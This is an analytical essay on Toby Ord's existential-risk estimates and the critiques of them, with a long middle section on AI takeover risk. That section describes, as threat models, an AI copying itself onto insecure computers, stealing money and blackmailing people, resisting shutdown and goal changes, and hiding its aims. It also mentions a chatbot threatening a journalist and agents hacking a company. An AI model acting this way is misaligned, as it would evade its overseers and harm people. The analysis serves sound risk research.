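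### Great-power war and other risk factors

Ord's table does not list war between great powers separately, though he thinks it matters more than most of the dangers listed. He calls it a risk factor, something that raises existential risk by making other dangers worse. In *The Precipice*, he estimates that total existential risk would fall by "something like a tenth" if the world were certain to avoid such a war. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

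That is 17 times his figure for nuclear war. The two figures are compatible because he expects most of the harm from great-power war to be indirect. He told Wiblin and colleagues that without the threat of such a war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. The table already includes this harm in its figures for AI, pandemics and other risks, so a separate line for war would count it twice.

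Risk factors also overlap. If either lasting peace or a strong treaty would prevent the same arms race, the risk from that race is counted under both factors, so their contributions can add up to more than the total risk. Ord called the idea of risk factors a "dangerous observation" because nearly everything affects existential risk somehow. Better education probably lowers it, for instance, and people could use that as a reason to keep doing what they already liked instead of working on neglected dangers.

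Much of the dispute over climate change is about its role as a risk factor. Ord said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its effect on other dangers and on the stability of civilisation. He agrees that it makes other risks worse. His rough guess is that existential risk over a century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change, so the indirect effect could be up to ten times the figure in the table.

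He is sceptical of stories in which two disasters coincide, because two independent events with a chance of 1 in 100 each will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. To test a less extreme version, he supposed a 1 in 20 chance of severe climate change that made another danger, such as natural pandemics, ten times worse. With his own figure for natural pandemics, the extra risk is:

0.05 × 9 × 0.01% = 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000

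The result is very different for the big risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics. Ord raised the possibility that even a middling amount of warming might strain governments enough to increase these two risks by a tenth. Climate change would then be responsible for about 1.2 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the top of his own range. He said he was only sketching combinations of numbers, and he invited others to put together the scariest cases they could. The answer depends on how badly governments under strain would handle AI and biotechnology, which climate models can't predict.

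### One in six and one in three

Ord's one in six is an all-things-considered estimate, so it already allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his business-as-usual estimate is about one in three. He compared the one-in-six risk to Russian roulette with one bullet in the gun, and the one-in-three risk to playing with two. He expects humanity to remove one bullet and thinks a serious effort could remove both.

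Ord found "business as usual" hard to define, since it might mean that current efforts stay at the same level or that they keep growing at the same rate. For his main estimate he preferred to use probability in its ordinary sense, as the chance that the event actually happens. But he also said that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure, because it is closer to the amount of risk that people could remove.

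The table has no business-as-usual column, so readers can't see which dangers Ord expects people to reduce. Those dangers must be among the largest, because eliminating the seven smallest would hardly change the total. In the interview he pointed to AI and engineered pandemics. Doubling those two figures alone brings the total to 29.5%, most of the way to one in three.

Ord expects the improvement because he thinks near misses will make the dangers impossible to ignore as the technologies mature, and that people will find the arguments for caution persuasive once they hear them in plain language. His total depends on this political forecast as much as on any judgment about viruses or machines. If people did only half as much as he expects, the risk would be about one in four.

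### What changed by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described how each of the largest risks had changed since he finished the book about five years earlier.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Many of the direst predictions assumed the highest of four standard emissions paths, and the world was now heading for somewhere between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and was 95% confident that the warming would be below 5°C. Ord noted that the new emissions path was partly humanity's own doing, while the narrower range meant only that the danger had always been smaller than believed. A lower chance of extreme warming makes it less likely that warming would trigger the unknown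 mechanisms behind most of his 1 in 1,000 estimate.

Nuclear risk had risen since Ord made his estimate. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had expected when he was writing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026, and the two countries could not extend it again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risks, had withdrawn from the field. Ord thought larger stockpiles were now the most likely outcome. Larger stockpiles would affect both halves of his original estimate, because one reason for the low 2% was that scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction.

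Ord saw large changes in both directions for pandemic risk. Researchers had developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample from a patient or from waste water might reveal a new pathogen early, and better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean indoor air. But health agencies had performed worse than he expected, and gain-of-function research was continuing much as before, even though investigators were about evenly split on whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory. Language models might also help people with little training make dangerous pathogens.

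Covid also tested Ord's hope that near misses would alert people to the danger. He had expected countries to unite against an obvious common threat, and they did for a few months before dividing along the usual political lines. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Ord didn't connect this with his one in three estimate, but it is evidence against the improvement assumed in his lower estimate of one in six.

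Ord gave no new probabilities. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. Such rounding can hide large changes. In his nuclear estimate, for example, if the chance of a full-scale war rose from 5% to 8%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential rose from 2% to 3%, the risk would more than double, from 0.1% to 0.24%, but the table would still list it as 1 in 1,000.

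## Why AI was given the largest share

The largest figure in Ord's table is 1 in 10, for unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

### Fifty per cent times twenty per cent

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a breakdown of the 1 in 10. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he saw about an 80% chance that humanity would come through still in charge of its future:

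0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, or 1 in 10

The 50% comes mostly from other people's opinions. Ord, whose first degree was in computer science, said it fitted what he knew of the field and was close to the number given by both typical AI experts and the general public. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from *The Precipice*, starts from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, which implies a chance well above 50% over a full century. They also gave even odds for every occupation within 122 years, which implies a chance below 50%, so Ord's figure falls between the two.

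The 20% figure has less support. Ord couldn't justify more than an 80% chance of success because the people trying to make AI share human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He did not use a model. He thought a reasonable person might start with a chance of losing control anywhere between 5% and 95%, and he saw no reason to start near zero and wait for proof. With a 50% chance of building such AI, that range gives a total AI risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

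Ord also took his two numbers from different groups. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome if human-level AI arrived. Using that figure instead of his 20% would make the AI risk 2.5%, a quarter of the figure in his table. He had a fair reason to prefer the specialists, who have thought hardest about the problem. However, few people who expect the problem to be easy make a career of it, so the specialists' pessimism is partly a result of self-selection, as it was among the participants at the 2008 conference.

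Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% figure for AI was "not all that different, really, from 2%", because a little evidence could move such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. In the table's caption, he allowed a smaller margin, a factor of 3.

### How humanity might lose control

The case for the 20% starts from the fact that people decide what happens to chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger. Ord attributes this to human mental abilities, among which he includes communicating, learning from earlier generations and working in teams. If people build something that surpasses them in these abilities, they will lose the advantage that put them in control and will need another way to stay in control.

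*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people will choose how they train AI.

Fodor, the critic who put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 500,000, made a different objection to the comparison. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously, which he attributes to cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained vast power through words. Fodor points out that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation, and that they mostly took over existing organisations. He thinks an AI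 without a body would struggle to inspire the same loyalty and fear.

This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that automatically brings power. But it leaves open whether AI could also learn to persuade and organise people. An AI safety researcher who replied to Fodor suggested replacing "intelligence" with whatever ability does let an agent dominate, then considering whether a future AI might have more of it than people do.

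The Nautilus extract describes how an AI could gain power without robots. The AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money through them, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things. The extract is much vaguer about how the AI would then take control of the world, and only lists possibilities, such as inventing new weapons or manipulating national leaders.

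An AI this powerful would be less alarming if its goals matched people's. When Ord was writing, one of the leading approaches to general AI was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. Designers can write the reward rule themselves or have the system infer it by observing people. Ord thought human values were too complex to write down, and that researchers were nowhere near inferring them from behaviour. People also disagree about values and change their minds. A slightly wrong goal may do little harm in a weak system, but a more powerful system can move the world further from what people wanted.

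A flawed copy of human values is not necessarily a disaster, though. Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI that would never seek power against people's wishes under any circumstances and one that doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets. The first may be very hard to achieve, but the second might require only limits on what the AI can do, good monitoring, and training that strongly discourages any power-seeking people can observe.

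According to the next part of the argument, people might be unable to correct a mistake. A system rewarded for a task will get less reward if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it feels no fear. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, and to acquire money and computers, which are useful for almost any purpose. Because people would interfere if they knew, it also has a reason to hide all this until they can no longer stop it.

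Fodor objected that this assumes a machine that tries to get as much reward as possible. People often settle for something good enough, follow habits or avoid risks, and an AI might do the same. He thought the first general AI could well be a computer simulation of a human brain, which people might teach good values the way they teach children. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also disputes the mathematical support for the argument, raising five challenges to recent theorems about whether agents with many different goals would seek power.

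Even researchers who worry about AI disagree about this step. One respondent to Fodor argued that a machine that perfectly pursued almost any fixed goal would be catastrophic, so AI research cannot safely continue on its present course. Another thought this proved little, since no real training process is close to perfect. He compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. He worried instead that training might accidentally produce a system with large-scale goals that nobody had chosen. If he is right, the danger depends on how particular training methods shape a system's goals, and it can't be determined from general arguments about intelligence.

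Ord accepted that his argument depends on AI being an agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve goals. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried about AI that only answered questions, if nobody could or wanted to turn it into an agent. But a system that chose its answers to get the highest ratings would still be an agent, with answers as its only actions.

Finally, the risk depends on somebody choosing to build a dangerous system. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that people would be less likely to do so as the danger became clearer. Ord replied that this had not been true of nuclear weapons, because their ability to guarantee mutual destruction was part of their appeal. He also expected the evidence about AI to remain uncertain enough for developers to disagree. If the real risk were 20% and developers' estimates ranged from 2% to 50%, the developer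 most likely to go ahead would be the one who underestimated the danger most, at 2%.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus on warming by the 1980s, but the problem kept getting worse. He also gives examples of restraint. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have chosen not to clone humans.

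A successful AI takeover would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, but it would not have to kill anyone. Ord said it wasn't clear that an AI that went badly wrong would want to kill everybody, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. Humans would still have lost their future if they lived only to serve the AI's purposes. Fodor doubted that an AI's rule would last, because a system clever enough to govern the world might change its values over time, as people do.

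### How far the total depends on AI

Without AI, the total risk in Ord's table would fall from 17.8% to 8.7%. It would fall almost as far using the estimate of Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Ord's at FHI, who put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1% to 1%. Garfinkel said that Ord's AI estimate was the only one with which he meaningfully disagreed. Aird knew of only one lower public estimate, Fodor's.

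| Assumption about AI | AI risk | Total with Ord's other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's table | 10% | 17.8% |
| Garfinkel's lower figure | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Garfinkel's upper figure | 1% | 9.6% |
| 95% chance of building it, 20% chance of losing control | 19% | 26.1% |

Every row except the first is an illustration, not anyone's forecast. Garfinkel said he would probably lower some of Ord's other figures too, because it is very hard to kill virtually everyone and civilisations have recovered from major collapses. So his own total would probably be below 9%.

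Garfinkel was optimistic partly because he expected slow progress. In a 2020 remark that Carlsmith quotes, he argued that if AI improves gradually and has a real tendency to pursue the wrong goals, people should notice "well before the point where it's catastrophic". They would then have time to solve the problem, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in frightening ways.

Carlsmith agrees that early failures would help but thinks relying on them is overoptimistic. People may notice a problem and still not know how to solve it. For example, punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting when people would catch them, so the warnings might stop while the danger remained. And some developers might go ahead despite the warnings, putting pressure on more careful competitors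 to do the same.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Ord's two numbers don't show most of the steps in the argument that building a superhuman AI could lead to humanity losing control of its future. Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070 by giving each step its own probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
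| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that are safe in practice are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

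Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and when he put low and high values into every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. Small increases in the probabilities of the first five steps, of between 6 and 12 percentage points, would double the original result. With those steps at 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, it would be 10.4%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

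Carlsmith was more confident than Ord that people would build such AI, even in less time, but he also set a lower bar for its capabilities. He thought a catastrophe was much less likely once it existed. His last five steps have a combined probability of 7.9%, compared with Ord's 20%.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a small number. Ten steps that are each 90% likely give only 35%. The result is right if the probabilities are, but critics think people systematically set them too low, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people are reluctant to write 98% or 99%, so every additional step lowers the result. They may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. For instance, if powerful AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would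 have learned that their safety methods didn't work, which should raise the probability of every later step.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares used a shorter, three-step version of the argument. He gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a risk of 77% by 2070. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

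Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about what a superhuman AI could do. The number of steps explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%, since Carlsmith's own three-step version also came to about 5%. Soares thinks that an AI that reasoned well enough could design microscopic machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everybody at once. He also expects AI's abilities to improve in jumps, because a design that is 90% finished doesn't have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved steadily. He also found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology or an unlimited ability to hack computers.

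Another criticism, from *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is that Carlsmith should have considered what a safe world would require, as well as what a catastrophe would require. The choice of outcome can greatly change the estimate. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen and each is 80% likely, the risk is 33%. If safety requires five things and each is 80% likely, the chance of safety is 33%, so the risk is 67%.

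Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He added shorter versions of the argument to his report, along with versions about things going well, and adjusted his probabilities until they all agreed. He noted that a catastrophe could happen without every step being true, so his 5% was a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for other routes. But he also pointed out that some events do require many things to happen, which an argument with only two or three steps may obscure. Ord's 20% is open to that criticism, since it uses one number for the whole struggle for control.

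### Fodor's one in 2,000

Fodor's estimate for AI is also a product of several steps. He agreed with Ord that superhuman AI was about as likely as not within a century. He then gave a 10% chance that it would be able to dominate humanity, 10% that it would have a reason to, and 10% that the result would be extinction or permanent domination:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

That is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. As with his pandemic estimate, Fodor warned readers not to take the number very seriously.

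Two of Fodor's 10% figures are hard to defend as separate steps. If an AI had already gained both the power and the motive to dominate humanity, a 90% chance that it would later lose control or change its mind seems very high. The safety researcher who replied to him put the chance of permanent domination at that point at 99%. Replacing Fodor's 10% with 99% would by itself raise his result to about 0.5%.

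The same researcher then estimated the whole risk in two ways. Using Fodor's steps, which the researcher read as describing a single AI that takes power, the result was about 1%:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.012

The 5% was so low because the researcher expected many AI systems to exist together, without one of them being far ahead. Combining the two middle steps allowed for a large number of systems taking power jointly, and gave about 8%:

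0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.079

So one person, whose beliefs hadn't changed, got two answers, one nearly seven times the other, because the first list of steps left out the scenario they considered most likely.

| Who | Period | Chance of building it | Chance of catastrophe if built | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | A century | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | To 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
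| Researcher replying to Fodor | A century | 80% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Ord | A century | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Soares | To 2070 | 85% | 90% | 77% |

These people's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI will be built differ by less than a factor of two, but their estimates of what would happen next differ by a factor of 900. They had slightly different kinds of AI in mind, but that is too small a difference to explain this pattern. Better forecasts of when such AI will arrive would therefore settle very little of the disagreement.

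### Language models and the race to build them

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the most advanced work towards general AI used game-playing agents, which learned to beat an opponent whatever the opponent tried. By February 2024, when he gave his talk on how the risks had changed, language models had taken the lead, and they were not inherently agents. Ord called this "a big deal" because the classic scenario of an agent seizing control no longer applied directly.

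He saw two ways this might reduce the chance of losing control. Developers could build safe AI that wasn't an agent and use it to help control later agents, or governments could ban advanced agents and still allow other AI. The problem of specifying human values had also changed. Game-playing systems had no information about those values, but language models had been trained on roughly a trillion words, including much fiction and ethics, that covered what people value. The remaining difficulty was getting the models to act on those values.

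Language models had improved very quickly, but Ord thought they might level off near human ability because they learned from human writing. Building superhuman AI might then require new methods and take longer.

Ord weighed this against the race between developers. Training language models takes so much computing power that the laboratories, once cautious and rather academic, had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly. In 2023 Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist. Ord thought it was only imitating a vengeful character, but he was worried that a company had released it in that state. Google responded to Microsoft by merging its two AI laboratories and concentrating on larger models and faster releases. Such competition raises the chance of losing control of AI, since it leaves less time for safety work and makes it harder for a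 laboratory to stop. Governments had meanwhile begun to take the danger seriously, which lowers that chance.

Ord concluded that the picture for AI was mixed, with no clear direction, and left his 1 in 10 as it was.

### The two factors in 2026

Ord's hope that powerful AI might not take the form of agents has since faded. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". Useful agents are evidence for both of Ord's factors. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is closer, and they bring back the goal-directed systems that his argument about losing control assumed. Language models still know far more about human values than the old game-playing systems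 did, so that part of his 2024 optimism still holds.

Agents have also begun to cause trouble outside the laboratory. In 2026, as Wiblin mentions, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident could raise or lower an estimate of the chance of losing control, depending on what developers do about it. Carlsmith lists unauthorised access to resources among the warning shots that should make people "very worried", because it shows how well current safety methods work. But he also thought it better for such failures to happen early, while people can still contain them.

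Specialists are still not confident that they can keep control of AI. A safety researcher who runs Resolution, a new nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies all have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thought the plans could work but said nobody had a strong argument that they would. Ord based his 20% on the same kind of testimony in 2020, so his method gives little reason to lower it.

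The estimates for building such AI are the ones that have clearly moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

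The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

If 80% replaces Ord's 50% and the 20% stays the same, the AI risk rises to 16% and his total to about 23%. The substitution is rough. The panel's AGI would have to match very good professionals, which is easier than surpassing humanity as a whole, but it would also have to be affordable, and the panel's deadline is about twenty years earlier than Ord's.

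The institute also collected the panel's predictions for a test run by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of the year-end forecast.

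Forecasts of AGI also tend to shift together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Moving the expected date from 2045 to 2035 hardly changes Ord's first factor, the chance of AGI within the century. It matters more for the chance of losing control, because it leaves ten fewer years to learn how to keep AGI under control.

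Ord's own forecast has changed too. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, by which he meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that had at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He stressed that the best short answer was "We don't know", and he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He originally gave a 50% chance for the whole century he was estimating, and he now gives 50% for its first 18 years, so his figure for the full century must now be considerably higher. If it is 90% and the chance of losing control is still 20%, the AI risk is 18%. To keep the risk at 1 in 10, he would have to lower his estimate of that chance of losing control to about 11%.

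Some of what Ord told Wiblin might justify a lower number. He thinks AI will probably not improve itself in a sudden explosion, and that even a superintelligent system would start out like a brilliant new graduate, needing six months to 20 years of experience to do senior jobs well. A slower transition gives people longer to notice mistakes, as Garfinkel had hoped. Current models also write out much of their reasoning in readable words, which Ord considers an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. But developers could give that up to build more capable systems. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence because nobody has yet shown that it would be safe.

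## Objections to the methods, and the replies

Ord based his 20% chance of losing control of AI on the opinions of specialists, and many other numbers in this field also come from opinion. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument.

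### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard and colleagues compared ten methods, including some that nobody had yet applied to existential risk, and rated each on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence available. The uncertainty criterion covers how well it copes with ignorance and bias, and whether it lets people state how confident they are. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use it, and utility is how much its results help people who set policy or explain risks to others.

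| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general premises, as in the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends the record of past or smaller events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works back from a disaster through the failures that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
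| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but lets the failures affect one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses detailed models of climate, disease or asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Takes one person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Takes the average or median of many judgments | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
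| Weighted surveys | Counts some people's judgments more than others', for example because of their track record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, questions them closely, or has them discuss and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability from the prices at which people trade | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

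Beard and colleagues rate no method highly on every criterion. They rate surveys above individual opinion for rigour because surveys pool many judgments, and they give individual opinion the lowest possible rating for handling uncertainty. They point out that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how confident they should be, but few of those who publish estimates report having had any.

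By these ratings, Ord's table uses one of the weaker methods, and the polls of AI researchers use a slightly better one. The ratings are informal opinions too, and they describe how a method usually performs. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's work on natural extinction is extrapolation, which is rated "low" for rigour, but it is more secure than most extrapolation because it claims only an upper bound.

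### Why weak estimates stay in use

Beard and colleagues worried more about how people use these methods than about which one they choose. They found that in many cases researchers go on citing numbers that come from a poor use of a method when better numbers exist. For example, people who study existential risk widely cite R. W. Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, but volcanologists often see it as pessimistic, and it is higher than most other estimates.

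A simple, clearly stated method can still give very different answers. Two groups estimated the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues think that researchers often leave out their uncertainty and their reasoning to protect their reputations. Admitting uncertainty may make them seem less credible, and setting out each step gives critics something to attack. Audiences also seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a careful one, and they often accept a famous person's number more readily than a group's.

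In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) was willing to bet that most of his readers had already seen the extinction figures from the 2008 conference survey, which he believes influenced his own change of career. He had come across them many times, but had never seen most of the other estimates that Beard and colleagues collected. He also notes that the survey had only 13 participants, according to Beard and colleagues' appendix, a detail missing from Sandberg and Bostrom's report. If all 13 answered the question about total extinction risk, the famous 19% is the seventh-highest answer.

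### Severity, and the cost of a better estimate

Seth Baum, the critic of the survival record, replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He pointed out that the chance of a disaster and the chance that it will be bad enough require different kinds of analysis:

chance of existential catastrophe = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the chance that the event happens, such as a nuclear war. *P*₂ is the chance that the harm reaches some threshold if it does. Baum follows the review in setting that threshold at the collapse of civilisation. Ord split his nuclear estimate in much the same way, into 5% and 2%.

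Nobody knows how much harm it would take to ruin humanity's future. Suppose there is a 5% chance of nuclear war this century, and that such a war has a 60% chance of killing half of humanity, a 30% chance of killing 90% and a 10% chance of killing 99%. If civilisation could never recover from losing 90% of people, *P*₂ is 40% and the total risk is 2%. If only the loss of 99% would be permanent, *P*₂ is 10% and the risk is 0.5%. Two people could agree on the chance of war and of each death toll and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of four.

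Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The table above largely supports this. The three methods with high accessibility have some of the lowest ratings for rigour, and the most rigorous method is the least accessible.

Interviews by the risk researcher David Manheim show that extra effort can draw more considered answers from experts. He wanted specialists in infectious disease to estimate the chance of a natural disease killing a billion people. They had little experience with probabilities and disputed that this could happen, so a questionnaire would probably have recorded only zeros. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them work out what properties the disease would need. By the end they largely agreed with one another, and only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop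 it.

Beard, Rowe and Fox replied to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted the trade-off but argued that researchers could easily do better on both counts. Their original review suggests how. Stating a range and setting out the reasoning take little extra work, and in one study an hour of training in probability noticeably improved people's forecasts. They also noted that "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgment as well as describe an event. If so, more data about wars or diseases will not be enough to set Baum's threshold.

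Baum's most practical point is that people often don't need the probability. If a government would fund a cheap vaccine programme whether the risk were 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000, it has no reason to pay for a better estimate, but it does need one when it must choose between that programme and something else.

### Numbers and words

Some critics object to using numbers at all. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post, argues that a number suggests a certainty its author doesn't have, and that nobody has a way to produce one. Ord's table is open to this objection because it lists all its estimates in the same column with the same warning about a factor of 3. His estimate for asteroids draws on decades of observation, while his 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

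Ord defends the use of numbers by arguing that words are worse, since a "serious" risk might mean one in ten or one in a million. He adds in *The Precipice* that some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50. The phrase also suggests that a danger is small enough to ignore, which may be a mistake when the danger is human extinction. Professionals also differ in how they read such words. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave differing interpretations of various expressions of probability.

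Ord also says he would love to be pinned down, because others can then correct him. This has worked to some extent. Fodor could show exactly where he disagreed about engineered pandemics because Ord had published a figure, which would not have been possible if Ord had only called the risk "serious".

Putting a number on a risk clarifies its size, but not what the risk includes. Ord's table put the risk from "unaligned AI" at 1 in 10, but Aird, in his comments on the table, could not tell what the term covered. It might include only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, or even ones that make nuclear war more likely as a side effect.

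Estimates may also suffer from anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Aird admitted that merely learning Ord's estimates had moved his own views significantly towards them. He considered this reasonable, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. But if everyone does the same, a dozen people may give similar figures that all come from one person's guess.

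Aird built his database partly to prevent this. He expected people to rely on Ord's figures for years, as they had on the 2008 survey, and hoped that a wide range of estimates would pull readers in different directions. He also offered a blank spreadsheet so people could write down their own numbers before looking at anyone else's. In the version he last updated in May 2023, Aird still warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent.

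The database's total-risk estimates show how little agreement there is. Of the eight that can be converted to a rate per century, three come from authors who used the doomsday argument, an example of the method Beard and colleagues rated lowest. A fourth is from Rees, who was estimating the end of present civilisation. The remaining four form two pairs:

| Estimate | Outcome | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
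| 2008 conference survey | Human extinction | 20.5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 17% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 1.25% |
| Metaculus users, median | Human extinction | 1.25% |

The average of the four estimates is 10%, which isn't close to any of them. Both high estimates came out of FHI's work, so they hardly count as independent confirmation of each other.

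Some estimators say openly that they have little confidence in their numbers. Aird records that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the risk of failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Christiano called the number made up and said he would give different ones if asked again.

Climate science already has a good compromise. Beard and colleagues praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for stating separately how likely something is and how confident the panel is in that judgment. Ord could have kept every number in his table and added a column for confidence, with "fairly high" next to asteroids and "very low" next to unforeseen risks. That would have answered much of the complaint about false precision without replacing the numbers with vague words.

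### Who chose the hazards

A large collection of estimates helps only if the people who made them don't all share the same outlook. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that what they call the techno-utopian approach dominates the field. It combines three beliefs: that people should aim for the largest possible total of well-being, that technologically enhanced "posthumans" could have much better lives than ours, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on people alive now. They consider this combination rare. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the first belief. The main research centres are also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depend heavily on very rich donors.

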